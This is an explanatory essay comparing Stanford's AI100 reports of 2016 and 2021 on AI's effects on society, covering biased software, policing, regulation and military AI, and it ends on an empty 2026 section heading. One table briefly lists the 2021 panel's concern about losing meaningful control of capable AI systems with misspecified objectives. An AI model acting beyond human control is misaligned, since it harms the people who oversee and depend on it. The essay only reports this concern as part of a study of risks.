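# How Stanford's AI100 Assessments Changed from the 2016 Report to the 2021 Report

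## What the two panels were asked to do

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford University project that convenes a panel of experts every five years to assess the state of AI and its effects on people and society. It began in the fall of 2014, and its founders planned for it to run for at least a century. The idea came from Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft. In 2008 and 2009, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), he had commissioned a one-year study of AI's long-term future. Separate groups looked at near-term concerns, more speculative outcomes, and law and ethics, as Horvitz (2014) recalled in *Reflections and Framing*, the memo that laid out AI100. Horvitz and his wife, Mary, created the project's endowment, according to the technology news site GeekWire. A Standing Committee oversees AI100,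 sets each panel's task, which it calls the charge, and recruits a chair. The Study Panel then writes the report.

A panel chaired by Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote AI100's first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016). A panel led by Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, wrote the next, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021). Stone's panel wrote mostly about what AI could do for city dwellers and what stood in the way, while Littman's gave far more room to harm that had already happened. Growing wariness in the field explains some of the difference, but the Standing Committee had also given the two panels different jobs.

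### A North American city in 2030

The 2016 panel worked in a hurry. Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist, chaired the Standing Committee at the time. According to her 2018 paper with Stone, *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, the committee had expected to spend several years shaping the project and drawing in social scientists and humanities scholars. Within months, AI was entering daily life so fast and attracting so much public scrutiny that the committee gave up this timetable. The panel brainstormed online, drafted its sections in one day in February 2016, settled its main messages at a meeting in July and published the report on September 1.

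The committee had considered a general survey of the field, or a close study of one technology or one area of application. It chose cities because the same people were likely to encounter many AI technologies there. The study was limited to North America because the panel had no time to do justice to the variety of cities elsewhere. In August, Grosz, Altman and colleagues (2015) set out the task in *Charge of the AI100 Standing Committee to the 2015-2016 Study Panel*. They wanted the panel to identify possible advances over the next 15 years and their influence on daily life, and to "help shape future outcomes for the better".

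From the start, according to Grosz and Stone, the committee also asked the panel to consider the design, ethical and policy challenges that the advances would raise, and what scientific, engineering, policy and legal work would be needed to achieve those advances. A panel with those instructions will naturally begin with a useful application and then look for obstacles to it, which is roughly what the 2016 report does.

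Stone's panel picked eight domains where it expected AI to matter most to urban life: transportation, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment and the workplace, and entertainment. For each domain, it looked back over the previous 15 years and ahead to the next 15. Military uses were outside its scope because of the urban focus, according to Grosz and Stone.

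### Fourteen questions about the world in 2021

Some readers of the 2016 report complained that its authors were too much alike. Grosz and Stone agreed, writing that the short schedule had left the panel less diverse in geography and field than they wanted. HuffPost's *Being Human in the Age of Intelligent Machines* praised the report as a guide to the technology but criticized the Standing Committee more sharply, noting that the word "society" appeared on almost every page and asking why the committee had no social scientist. It was right that the committee had none, since six of the seven people who wrote the 2015 charge came from computer science or biomedical research, and the seventh, Deirdre Mulligan, was a legal scholar.

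By 2021 the committee had 13 members, including the sociologist Judy Wajcman, the philosopher Patrick Lin and the anthropologist Mary L. Gray. The enlarged committee called for workshop proposals from around the world, received more than 100, and funded two workshops, both held in 2019. "Prediction in Practice" covered AI predictions of human behavior, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, where the data don't capture the social side of people's decisions. "Coding Caring" covered AI in care work and the role of gender and labor relations in that work. The preface to the 2021 report presents both workshops as a response to feedback on the 2016 report.

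In the summer of 2019, the committee drew on the workshops to write a new charge, titled "Permeating Influences of AI in Everyday Life: Hopes, Concerns, and Directions". It dropped the focus on a North American city and asked about people and societies worldwide, especially about uses that affect individuals directly, such as loan approvals, criminal sentencing, healthcare and emotional care. The committee also wanted an assessment that later panels could repeat. Horvitz had remarked that it takes at least two points to define a line, so the committee wrote 12 standing questions for Littman's panel and its successors to answer.

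Several of these concern the science: the most important advances, the open grand challenges, the mysteries of human intelligence, the prospects for more general AI, and whether building human ways of thinking into machines works as an engineering strategy in the long run. Others concern public opinion, the duties of governments, the division of labor between universities and industry, and socioeconomic relationships. Standing question 9 is about the most promising opportunities, and question 10 reads, in full, "What are the most pressing dangers of AI?" Two workshop questions, on prediction in high-stakes public decisions and on AI in physical and emotional care, bring the total to 14.

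The 2021 commission included one question on AI's opportunities and one on its dangers, so it did not favor either. It did require a chapter on dangers, which the committee had not asked of Stone's 2016 panel. Although the 2021 scope was wider, none of the 14 questions mentions military AI. The panel covered it as a case study in its answer on governments.

Littman's panel dropped the 2016 report's eight-domain structure and noted how the 2021 report covered each domain. Transportation, robots and healthcare reappear as areas of technical advance. Education appears mainly as the need to teach people about AI. Low-resource communities, public safety and entertainment (by now chiefly social networks) return mostly as areas of concern, and employment appears only in relation to economics. The 2021 report also adds finance and recommendation systems.

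### The members of the two panels

Each panel had 17 members. The mix of disciplines moved a good deal:

| Main field | 2016 panel | 2021 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science, AI and robotics | 13: Peter Stone, Rodney Brooks, Julia Hirschberg, Oren Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, Greg Hager, Ece Kamar, David Parkes, Shivaram Kalyanakrishnan, Kevin Leyton-Brown, Milind Tambe, Julie Shah, Astro Teller | 8: Michael Littman, Craig Boutilier, Finale Doshi-Velez, Charles Isbell, Hiroaki Kitano, Melanie Mitchell, Julie Shah, Toby Walsh |
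| Law, in 2021 always combined with sociology or economics | 1: Ryan Calo | 3: Ifeoma Ajunwa, Gillian Hadfield, Karen Levy |
| Economics | 1: Erik Brynjolfsson | 1: Guy Berger |
| Political science and policy | 1: AnnaLee Saxenian | 2: Michael Horowitz, Terah Lyons |
| Physics and computational biology | 1: William Press | none |
| Philosophy, psychology and information studies | none | 3: Shannon Vallor, Steven Sloman, Morgan Currie |

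Four of the seventeen members of the 2016 panel were trained outside computing, compared with nine of seventeen in 2021. The 2021 panel included Ajunwa and Levy, who hold doctorates in sociology as well as law degrees, and Vallor, a philosopher who works on the ethics of AI. Levy had also helped organize "Prediction in Practice" and Currie had helped organize "Coding Caring", two workshops that the report drew on.

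The panel's geographic makeup changed less. Only five of the 2021 members worked outside the United States: Currie and Vallor in Britain, Hadfield in Canada, Kitano in Japan and Walsh in Australia. That is a narrow range of countries for a report on AI's effects worldwide, and no member was based in Africa, Latin America, India or China.

Some people worked on both reports. Shah, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sat on both panels. Stone, who chaired the 2016 panel, went on to chair the Standing Committee that oversaw the 2021 one, and Brynjolfsson joined him there. Littman's panel acknowledged the committee's comments on "everything from tone to detailed word choices" and thanked Stone for finding ways through differences of opinion. The committee's new sociologists and philosophers therefore helped the panel shape the change in tone between the reports.

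### The annotations

The 2021 panel was also asked to reflect on the 2016 report and indicate what had changed and what had stayed the same. Shah led the preparation of the resulting appendix of annotations. Each entry, listed by page number, quotes a few words from the 2016 report, and most add a comment, a pointer to the relevant 2021 answer, or both. Some comments are trivial, such as the note beside "seventeen-member" that the 2021 panel also had 17 people. Others run to a paragraph and correct a forecast or reject the earlier wording. In the online edition, the annotations pop up over the 2016 text.

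The annotations are unusual because expert panels seldom review their predecessors' work page by page. They interpret the 2016 report from the perspective of 2021, and they involve some guesswork. For instance, where the 2016 report mentions systems "compatible with human cognition", the annotators wrote that the 2016 panel was "probably referring to" machines that collaborate directly with people, rather than to the problem of giving powerful AI the right objectives.

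*Annotations on the 2016 Report*, an appendix by the 17 panelists of Littman et al. (2021), opens with a general comparison of the two reports. It summarizes the challenges listed in 2016 as developing safe and reliable hardware, fitting AI smoothly to the experts who work with it, gaining the public's trust, overcoming fears that machines would push people aside at work, and keeping new entertainment from crowding out human contact. The 2016 panel had foreseen many potential harms but tended to offset each one with an abstract description of a better future, within reach "through careful deployment". By 2021, the later panel wrote, many of the harms were "no longer hypothetical" and were not merely technological problems to be solved. The panel added that this shift shows in how each report uses words like "bias", "privacy", "security" and "safety".

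In a later entry, the annotators commented on the title phrase "AI and Life in 2030" and observed that their own report was largely about life in 2021. They called this difference superficial in one sense, since each panel started from the technology of its day and tried to extrapolate. But they also noted that more people could now see AI's effects, so more of the conversation consisted of "society looking toward AI instead of from the AI field toward the future". They in effect attributed part of the change to who was speaking, since more people now had the expertise and motivation to talk about AI, and they thought it natural for a more varied community to begin by reflecting on itself.

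### Whether the 2016 report was optimistic

Grosz and Stone wrote that Stone's panel wanted a "balanced and sober assessment" from people at the heart of the technology, so it deliberately gave little weight to positions it considered excessively optimistic or excessively pessimistic, both of which filled the popular press. The messages that Grosz and Stone singled out from the report partly support this. They include that AI can serve good or nefarious purposes and that society invests too little in research on AI's social implications.

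Most of the reactions they recorded were signs that people were reading and using the report. *The New York Times*, NPR and the BBC covered it, and it helped shape a series of workshops sponsored by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. People asked to translate it, teachers used it in AI classes, and the Prime Minister of Finland invited Stone to speak at the announcement of a national AI strategy in February 2017. The only criticism in their account is the one about the panel's makeup.

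Other readers did find the report too cheerful, for largely unrelated reasons. MIT Technology Review's *AI Wants to Be Your Bro, Not Your Foe* (2016) quoted the physicist Max Tegmark, who thought the panel was perhaps too hasty in dismissing the risks of unforeseen technological shifts. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, accepted the panel's statement that AI posed no imminent threat to humankind but questioned its rosy outlook. The HuffPost essayist, who summed up the report's message as "don't be afraid!", worried instead about what would happen to laid-off workers and their families, and who would share in the wealth their replacements produced. The 2021 panel's comparison is much closer to this complaint than to Tegmark's.

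The 2016 report can fairly be called optimistic only in a limited sense. It took a position between the extremes it saw in the press, utopia and killer robots, but that position tells readers little about how an ordinary system will treat the people subject to it. On that question, the report named the risks and generally expected good design and careful use to contain them.

### Comparing answers to different questions

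The technology, the questions and the panel members all changed between 2016 and 2021, and any of these changes could explain a difference between the two reports. The Standing Committee had already added more social scientists and humanities scholars when Grosz and Stone wrote in 2018, and it set the new charge in the summer of 2019, more than a year before Littman's panel started work in the fall of 2020. The shift toward social consequences therefore began with the committee that commissioned the report. But the committee was responding to AI's spread into lending, sentencing and care, so the new charge was partly a result of the change in technology and can't be treated as a competing explanation.

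The best evidence of a real change comes from applications that both panels discussed, where the later panel could point to something that had happened in between. A danger that appears only in the answer to standing question 10 is weaker evidence, because nobody had asked Stone's panel that question. According to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), a seminar announcement from the institute that now runs the study, a panel under the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge published the third report, "AI Goes Mainstream", in November 2026 and returned to the same standing questions. That makes the third report easier to compare with the 2021 report.

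## From possible harms to documented harms

Both panels wrote about biased software, police surveillance and public trust in AI. Stone's 2016 panel had few cases of actual harm to support its warnings, while Littman's 2021 panel had several.

### Bias

Stone and colleagues wrote that an AI application may reflect the biases of the people who design and use it, and noted that some speech recognition worked badly for women and for people with accents. They also warned that a system could discriminate by race through a stand-in such as a zip code. But they thought AI tools could significantly reduce the well-documented biases of people who decide on loans and jail terms. "Well-deployed" prediction tools might even detect and remove human bias, they wrote, though keeping bias out of the data remained "a deep technical challenge".

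AI100's 2021 panel responded in its annotations that bias comes from more than the data, because human choices affect how any machine learning system is built. This is slightly unfair to Stone's 2016 panel, which had mentioned designers and users. The annotators also wrote that the 2016 report had treated bias as a problem for developers to address. They called bias a sociotechnical challenge, meaning that it arises from people and institutions as well as software, and that technical solutions can address only part of it.

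The best support for this in the 2021 report is the Optum algorithm, which identified patients who might benefit from extra medical care. Its designers left race out of the inputs and used each patient's expected future cost to the healthcare system as a measure of how ill the patient was. But at the same level of medical need, care for Black patients costs $1,800 a year less on average, so a Black patient had to be sicker to have the same expected cost. The mistake was using cost to measure need, so even perfectly accurate cost data would not have fixed it.

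The 2021 panel also cited a recruiting tool that Amazon discarded in 2018 because historical data had made it systematically biased against women. An audit of another tool, used to screen résumés, found that its two strongest predictors of a good employee were being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse. The 2016 panel had hoped that auditing would be one of AI's advantages, since programs are "inherently more easily audited than humans". The annotators agreed that programs are easier to inspect than people, but noted that people can answer questions, while the decisions of many learned systems seem to have no meaningful justification.

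Stone's panel had compared AI with people, and none of these cases settles that comparison. Amazon's tool learned from past data, so the hiring before it had presumably favored men too. But the cases do show that large companies built biased systems, apparently without meaning to, so "well-deployed" is a much harder condition to meet than it looked in 2016. People also struggle to agree on a test of success. The 2021 panel noted rapid growth in research on fair algorithms, but also said that cultures differ so much over what is fair that statistical limits on a system's outputs won't be enough.

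### Policing and surveillance

The 2016 report expected North American cities to rely heavily on AI for public safety by 2030. It described surveillance cameras as more useful for solving crimes than for preventing them, because software identified events poorly and police lacked the staff to watch so much video. Better AI would help with both problems and might catch police malpractice, but it could also spread surveillance further. The report traced predictive policing, which forecasts where and when crimes are likely and who may commit them, to the New York Police Department's CompStat system. It mentioned the film *Minority Report* and the danger of police targeting innocent people, but immediately added that well-deployed tools could reduce human bias and that research should make sure they did.

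The annotators called this a balanced view, whose tone suggested "that the path can be negotiated to largely realize the benefits". Their own panel was more worried. The main example in AI100's 2021 report is PredPol, crime-prediction software originally developed by the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles. A case study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, published in October 2016, a month after Stone's panel finished, found that in one US city the approach disproportionately predicted crime in areas with more non-white and low-income residents.

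The 2021 panel was concerned about how courts interpret the estimates of sentencing algorithms, as well as about the estimates themselves. A judge may treat a probability that a defendant will reoffend as a near certainty, a mistake the tools' designers had warned against. Adding a confidence level to each prediction doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it intelligently.

The 2016 section on policing, which Stanford has reprinted online as *Public Safety and Security (Annotated)*, doesn't mention facial recognition. In the 2021 report, it was the most prominent surveillance technology. In its answer to standing question 6, on public opinion, AI100's panel described a movement against police use of facial recognition that peaked in the summer of 2020, after protests over police violence and systemic racism. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced some kind of pause. Campaigners in Europe, the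 United States, China and Britain were resisting its indiscriminate use on the public. The creator of YOLO, a widely used system for detecting objects in images, had stopped working on it, citing concerns about its military uses and privacy.

The annotators added that the limits on police use of facial recognition arguably came from a lack of trust in law enforcement, not in AI, although the software's inconsistent performance hadn't helped. If so, more accurate software would not have ended the opposition.

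The 2016 report said that computer vision, speech analysis and gait analysis could help guards and interrogators detect deception and criminal behavior. In a reversal that went without an annotation, the 2021 report described growing criticism of "unscientific" attempts to predict behavior from people's faces, gait or apparent sentiment, which critics were calling a "new phrenology".

On privacy, the annotators claimed somewhat more than their evidence supports. They thought the 2021 report confirmed the earlier worries because it shows governments and companies carrying out "mass intrusions into the privacy rights of citizens". That wording also appears in the caption to a photo from an AI conference, where Google's software has matched faces to names. According to the caption, the same method, applied to huge collections of online images, could identify strangers in public and so make mass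 intrusions easier. The panel was worried about this capability, but the caption doesn't document an actual intrusion. The PredPol study is firmer evidence that harm was no longer hypothetical.

### Trust

Government agencies were already using predictive models to find children at risk of lead poisoning, and Stone and colleagues thought AI could do much more for poor communities if agencies built trust with them. Los Angeles, for example, had more than 5,000 homeless young people, many of them wary of authority. The panel suggested that AI might identify peer leaders in their social networks who could pass on advice about avoiding HIV. It also recommended, for AI in general, explaining a system's decisions, letting people participate in its use and managing their expectations, since frustrated users lose trust and give up.

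The annotators disliked this framing because they thought talk of building trust suggests that the main obstacle is persuading communities to accept AI's help. They observed that trust is much less prominent in the 2021 report, partly because the panel did not want to treat it as an "add on" once a system is in place. Developers should make a system worthy of trust by bringing the people it will affect into the design process early.

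The answer to the first workshop question, on predictions in high-stakes public decisions, explains why early involvement might matter. Before anyone builds a system, someone must decide what it will predict. A tool that allocates scarce permanent housing might define need as the likelihood of requiring public assistance or of returning to homeless services, and the choice can greatly affect who gets a home. AI100's panel noted that when subsidies go to families facing a sudden loss of income, slightly different versions of the same policy goal can reverse the order in which families qualify. By the time an agency presents a finished tool and starts building trust, someone has already made these choices.

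The panel also preferred the word "integration" to "deployment", because it thought "deployment" implied dropping a ready-made system into a place without regard for local needs. Judges, caseworkers and police officers shape what a system does in practice, so developers need their knowledge. Sometimes the right decision is not to use AI, particularly where a technical fix would hide the causes of a social problem.

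This account is sensible, but it gives little evidence that early involvement works. The panel itself called collaborative design "promising" and warned against token participation. Its main example of failed integration is the use of AI to treat COVID-19 patients, which produced systems that were "not fit for clinical use". Researchers struggled to share good data, too few people understood both medicine and data science, and expectations were too high. Those problems had little to do with whether patients had a say in the design. The two panels were also closer than the annotations suggest. Stone's panel had wanted public participation too, though more in the use of AI systems than in their design.

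### Social media and misinformation

The 2016 report covers social networks under entertainment, and the main concern it raises about them is lost human contact. Stone and colleagues observed that children often seemed happier at home on their devices than outside with friends. The annotators found it "interesting to note" how much the concerns had changed. By 2021 the dangers getting the most attention were misinformation and filter bubbles, in which personalized feeds narrow what each person sees.

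But Stone's panel had come closer to this on the next page. It expected media companies to use data on people's preferences to tailor content to each individual, and thought this might create the conditions for "media conglomerates acting as 'Big Brothers'" that control the ideas specific people encounter. The panel left open whether society would prevent this. Beside the passage, the annotators wrote of the conglomerates, "Arguably, they emerged", and added that discussion had moved on to mitigating the harm.

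The 2016 panel anticipated that platform owners would have power over what people see, but gave less attention to outsiders exploiting the same technology. The 2021 panel listed criminals, rogue states, extremists and special interest groups among those who could manipulate people with fake video or bots that feign consensus. It wrote that AI could become "a tool for fascism". It also feared that arguments about what is real would quickly become arguments about who gets to decide, which often serve entrenched interests.

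The evidence here is weaker than for bias. The panel reported that people were already using deepfakes, AI-made images and videos of things that never happened, for revenge porn and identity theft. But in discussing threats to democracy, it named no particular campaign and measured no effect on voters. Limited access may be part of the reason, since the panel noted elsewhere that AI's influence on polarization is easiest to study when companies let academics use their data and platforms.

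### Techno-solutionism

The 2021 panel's name for treating AI as a cure-all, when it is merely a tool, is techno-solutionism. It called this one of AI's most pressing dangers, because technology often creates larger problems in the process of solving smaller ones. The answer to standing question 10 covers six dangers in all, and the panel had much better evidence for some than for others:

| Danger | What worried the panel | Cases in its answer |
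|---|---|---|
| Losing meaningful control of AI | Systems are becoming more capable and more deeply embedded in infrastructure, and their objectives are easy to misspecify | None |
| Spying and killing at scale | AI makes it easier to build machines that do either | None |
| Techno-solutionism | People apply AI to every social problem and assume it is less biased than they are | Amazon's recruiting tool; automated social services that shut out migrants |
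| A statistical view of justice | Courts, police and employers mistake probabilities for facts | PredPol; the résumé-screening tool |
| Disinformation | Fake videos and bots undermine social trust | No named campaign |
| Discrimination in medicine | Systems fail patients whom their data or design overlooks | Optum; a melanoma detector |

The harm from the melanoma detector was predicted rather than documented. The detector was more accurate than doctors in one study, but its training data came mostly from light-skinned groups. The panel feared that it would miss cancers in Black patients, whose five-year survival rate is already 17 percentage points lower than that of white patients.

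The 2016 report predicted that self-driving vehicles with on-time pickup and delivery would reshape cities, "as traffic jams and parking challenges become obsolete". Commenting on this prediction, the annotators wrote that several passages in the report "could be interpreted as examples of this kind of techno-solutionism", but they did not identify the others. One candidate is the suggestion that AI might provide "mitigations and solutions" for joblessness and other social problems.

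The parking passage fits the charge fairly well. It presents a better vehicle as enough to end a problem that also depends on where people live and how much they travel. On the next page, Stone's panel predicted that people would live farther from work, which could easily increase traffic. But the charge is too broad for the whole report, because the panel usually attached conditions to its hopes and asked for more research on AI's social effects.

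Stone's panel also warned that public fear and suspicion of AI would slow its development or drive it underground, and so hold back work on safety. It said that if society approached AI with "a more open mind", the technology could change life greatly for the better. The annotators were "less sanguine" and blamed an attitude of "build now, see if it helps later" for technology that harmed vulnerable people disproportionately and became embedded in larger systems before anyone could easily remove it.

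The two panels were partly discussing different groups. Stone's panel was asking the public to be open-minded, while the annotators were criticizing people who build and release AI. Someone could consistently want a curious public and cautious developers. But the annotators had identified a gap in the 2016 argument, which considered the harm suspicion might do and paid much less attention to the damage from welcoming a harmful system. By 2021 several leading AI conferences required papers to discuss their possible negative consequences for society.

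### How far the panels disagreed

The 2021 panel acknowledged that the 2016 panel had discussed discrimination, inequality and the replacement of workers "extensively". Grosz and Stone had also written in 2018 that the 2016 panel expected AI to create "profound societal and ethical challenges".

The PredPol study, the end of Amazon's recruiting tool, the Optum story and the companies' retreat from facial recognition all came after September 2016. This new evidence only partly explains the change in emphasis between the reports. Stone and colleagues opened their 2016 overview by stating that AI was changing daily life "almost entirely in ways that improve human health, safety, and productivity". AI100's 2021 panel wrote that machine learning had entered the real world in ways "both promising and concerning". Stone's panel already knew enough about speech recognition and zip codes to have written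 the same in 2016.

The larger disagreement was over who should fix the problem. In 2016 the panel told developers of airport security systems to avoid data that reflected past bias, and looked to researchers to make policing tools fairer. The 2021 panel kept those duties and gave a role to people outside the laboratory. It said frontline workers and affected communities should help shape a system, and independent reviewers should be able to check whether the system's reasons for a decision are consistent with the rules. It also suggested using AI to predict the behavior of powerful public institutions as well as that of the people who depend on them.

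### Recordings and the public's say in 2026

In 2021, AI100's panel could still illustrate the limits of fake images with a computer-generated portrait that was missing its right shoulder. The 2026 panel treated convincing fakes as a present danger. One of the new report's 12 main findings, as listed in Smith (2026), *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, is that AI-generated images, audio and video have ended the century-old assumption that photographs and recordings are inherently trustworthy evidence. People now have a reason to doubt genuine recordings too.

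The 2021 panel urged AI researchers to talk with the public as well as educate it. It cited a 2019 survey in which positive attitudes to AI were more common among people who were wealthy, educated, male or experienced with technology, so the people most comfortable with AI were far from representative of those it affects. By 2026, Smith reports, AI was reshaping billions of lives, and the panel found that the public had had little say in its development and deployment.

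## From removing obstacles to calling for oversight

Stone's 2016 panel ended its report with a chapter on public policy. Littman's 2021 panel, answering a standing question about how governments should act, called for more oversight. But the reports differ less than the 2016 panel's talk of removing "impediments" suggests, because it meant obstacles to investigating AI, which had little to do with rules on selling it.

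### Three recommendations in 2016

Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Prospects and Recommendations for Public Policy*, expected AI's wide effects to require new or retooled laws, but they didn't want those laws to amount to "more" or "stricter" regulation. They wanted policy to encourage helpful innovation, spread expertise, and get companies and citizens to take responsibility for the social problems AI raises.

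AI100's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future* contains the panel's three recommendations. The first was for every level of government to acquire technical expertise in AI. Without it, officials might refuse to permit a promising application because they couldn't judge its safety, or take the word of industry technologists and approve a sensitive one that nobody had vetted properly.

The second recommendation was to remove impediments to research on the fairness, security, privacy and social impacts of AI systems. The panel named two American laws: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking, and the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids people to bypass technical locks. Some readings of these laws left it unclear whether academics and journalists could legally reverse engineer a company's AI system to evaluate it. The panel considered such research critical for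 holding AI accountable when it can do physical or other material harm. This recommendation was nearly the opposite of deregulation, because clearer law would have exposed companies to more scrutiny.

The third recommendation was to increase public and private funding for interdisciplinary studies of AI's effects on society. Researchers could then study questions such as who is responsible when a self-driving car crashes, and what protection society owes people whose skills AI makes obsolete.

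None of these recommendations would have required anything of companies. They would have improved what officials and researchers knew and left the rules to the agency overseeing each industry.

### The case against strict rules

In 2016 the United States regulated AI according to its use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversaw medical devices, including how their makers engineered the software. The Federal Aviation Administration controlled drones, and other agencies covered financial trading and consumer products. The panel thought some of these arrangements would need adapting and others might have to be "fundamentally reconfigured".

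The 2016 panel also saw a practical difficulty in regulating software, because developers often assemble it from components made by several suppliers, most of whom aren't writing for any particular use. The panel thought it neither feasible nor desirable to hold all those suppliers to the standards of the most critical applications, but unwise to allow unregulated components in safety-critical systems. Its only proposed solution was more expertise for regulators. Google, Facebook and Amazon had already lobbied to keep their products from being designated as critical infrastructure, arguing that regulation would slow their development and hurt innovation. The panel reported this argument without endorsing it, and predicted that interest in regulating such software would grow anyway.

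Near the end of the chapter, the panel wrote that pressure for tougher regulation was probably inevitable. It feared that badly chosen rules would stifle innovation or send it abroad. Its main evidence was a study of privacy regulation in the United States and four European countries. In France and Spain, which had strict and detailed rules, companies focused on compliance and avoiding fines. The United States and Germany set broader goals but backed them with transparency requirements and serious enforcement, and companies there took more responsibility for protecting privacy.

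The study gives good reason to avoid overly detailed rules but little reason to regulate lightly, because the countries that did better also enforced their laws. The panel seems to have recognized this, since it wanted regulators to encourage transparency and accountability to people outside the company. Deirdre Mulligan, one of the study's two authors, had helped write the panel's charge.

### What governments had done by 2021

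By 2021, more than 60 countries had engaged in national AI initiatives since the 2016 report, according to AI100's *How should governments act to ensure AI is developed and used responsibly?* Few had moved definitively to regulate AI itself, apart from rules on data. As of 2020, 24 countries allowed autonomous vehicles to operate in limited settings. These figures are better evidence of interest than of oversight, because a national initiative may consist largely of research funding, and a law that lets driverless cars onto certain roads grants permission to use them.

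The European Union had been the most active in proposing concrete rules. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covered some automated decisions, and in April 2021 the EU published a plan meant to lead to a legal framework for AI. Canada was considering a bill that gave people a stronger right to an explanation of automated decisions. The 2021 panel didn't discuss whether the GDPR had produced the compliance mentality that worried the 2016 panel, which would have been a useful test of the 2016 argument.

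Companies, governments and research groups had also published at least 117 documents on AI principles between 2015 and 2020, most of them from companies. Littman's panel called such efforts laudable but thought they were of limited use unless they fit with enforceable government oversight. Stone's panel had hoped that policy would foster corporate responsibility, but by 2021 there were several years of corporate promises to look at, and Littman's panel was less willing to rely on them.

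The 2021 panel was still cautious about new laws. The United States continued to regulate AI product by product. The panel wrote that a common approach across industries might be more consistent on an issue such as data use, but thought it was too early to design one. For social media, it called international oversight "of some kind" essential, but conceded there were few easy answers about which policies to enact or who should regulate.

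The panel was clearer about timing, writing that "AI moves quickly and governments move slowly." It wanted more agencies to fund research into how well regulation works, as the FDA does. Regulators could also concentrate on the riskiest activities and ease the burden on the rest. Researchers, professional organizations and governments had begun to develop impact assessments for algorithms, similar to the environmental studies done before a construction project. The Federal Aviation Administration's drone test sites already sent the agency incident reports to inform its rules. Another proposal, from a paper co-written by panel member Gillian Hadfield, was for governments to hire private companies as regulators.

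Stone's panel could have accepted most of that list, because test sites and risk-based rules make it possible to deploy useful technology while learning where it fails.

### Research access and approval for care technologies

The 2021 panel also wanted governments to spend much more on AI research and regulation, and it called for federal data and computing resources that researchers outside the large companies could use. It reported that industry led investment in AI and that many researchers were leaving universities for companies. It relayed a concern that topics that might conflict with commercial interests would be underexplored. University groups without enough data or computing power will struggle to check what companies say about their own products.

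This request has the same purpose as the 2016 recommendation on impediments, which was to let independent researchers study commercial AI. Stone's panel worried that the law might stop researchers, while Littman's worried that they lacked the means. The older recommendation was still needed in 2021, because clear legal protection would have let researchers test at least some products without a company's cooperation.

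The 2021 panel was strictest about AI in care. Stone's 2016 panel observed that technology had done little for older people at home over the previous 15 years, but expected this to change as a generation more comfortable with computers grew old. It looked forward to home health monitoring, intelligent walkers and wheelchairs, and automated transportation that would keep people independent for longer.

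In its answer to the second workshop question, Littman's panel described similar benefits. Devices could remind people with Alzheimer's disease to take their medicine, and chatbots could help veterans with post-traumatic stress. Some patients might even prefer a robot's help with intimate bodily functions, because it wouldn't judge them. But the panel wrote that good care requires respect and dignity, "things that we simply do not know how to code". It wanted AI to support relationships between patients and caregivers without replacing the caregivers. It called for developers to slow down and for care technologies to require approval before they reached the market.

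The 2016 recommendations don't go that far. Stone's panel had complained in its healthcare chapter that the FDA was slow to approve innovative diagnostic software, and it saw the approval process partly as a barrier between patients and better treatment. The 2021 panel saw approval as protection for people who may be unable to judge a product or refuse it.

### Principle or emphasis

The 2021 panel's own verdict, in its annotations, points both ways. Beside the 2016 report's overview, the annotators noted that their own report paid much less attention to removing impediments. Yet they praised the three recommendations, and they judged that the two reports broadly agreed about regulation. The recommendations do have close counterparts in 2021:

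| Recommendation in 2016 | Closest request in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Build AI expertise at every level of government | Build the expertise to apply safety standards to military AI; study which kinds of regulation work |
| Remove impediments to research on AI's fairness, security, privacy and social impacts | Provide data and computing resources; collaborate with companies to gain access to their platforms |
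| Spend more on interdisciplinary studies of AI's effects | Spend more on research, including work that crosses disciplines |

The two reports therefore differ mostly in emphasis. Both panels favored adapting existing agencies over creating one law for all of AI, and both worried about rules that would become outdated. The harms documented by 2021, especially from biased software and police use of facial recognition, gave the later panel more reason to discuss enforcement at length.

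The demand for approval of care technologies does reflect a difference of principle over who should bear the burden of uncertainty. If nobody knows yet whether a companion robot is good for someone with dementia, a rule requiring approval makes the manufacturer wait. Stone's panel was more concerned about what patients lose while they wait. But Littman's panel asked for such a rule only for care technologies, not for AI in general.

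### Military AI and national rivalry

Littman's panel included a case study of lethal autonomous weapons, a military use of AI, which the 2016 report had left out. Once activated, these weapons can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Dozens of countries had operated limited versions for decades, such as automatic defenses that protect ships from incoming attacks. The newer worry was that advances in AI would produce weapons that threatened international stability, including drones for targeted killing. Researchers asked who would be accountable for such killings, and whether the weapons would spread.

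Governments hadn't even agreed on what counted as an autonomous weapon, though they had debated these weapons since 2013 under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons. Many smaller countries wanted a ban. The United States, Russia and NATO members generally replied that international humanitarian law already covered these weapons, and that over-regulating technology nobody had deployed yet was dangerous. China endorsed a ban in theory, but AI100's 2021 panel pointed out that China's definition excluded many of the systems people were worried about. Thirteen countries had discussed legislation, but only Belgium had passed any.

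The panel took no side on a ban. It thought wider military use of AI was inevitable in areas such as logistics and surveillance, and welcome in mine clearing. It asked governments to acquire enough technical expertise to apply safety and reliability standards, which extends the 2016 report's first recommendation to the armed forces.

The same answer also covered rivalry between countries, which the 2016 report, a study of North American cities, had little reason to discuss. The panel put US government spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.5 billion in 2020, and China's at an estimated $9.4 billion in 2018. These figures are hard to compare because they come from different years and the American one omits classified work. The panel also warned that authoritarian governments could use AI to strengthen surveillance of their citizens. It hoped that international coordination would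 ease the tension, and pointed to the Global Partnership on AI, which the G7 countries established in 2020, and to a new initiative between the United States and the European Union.

### War and law in 2026

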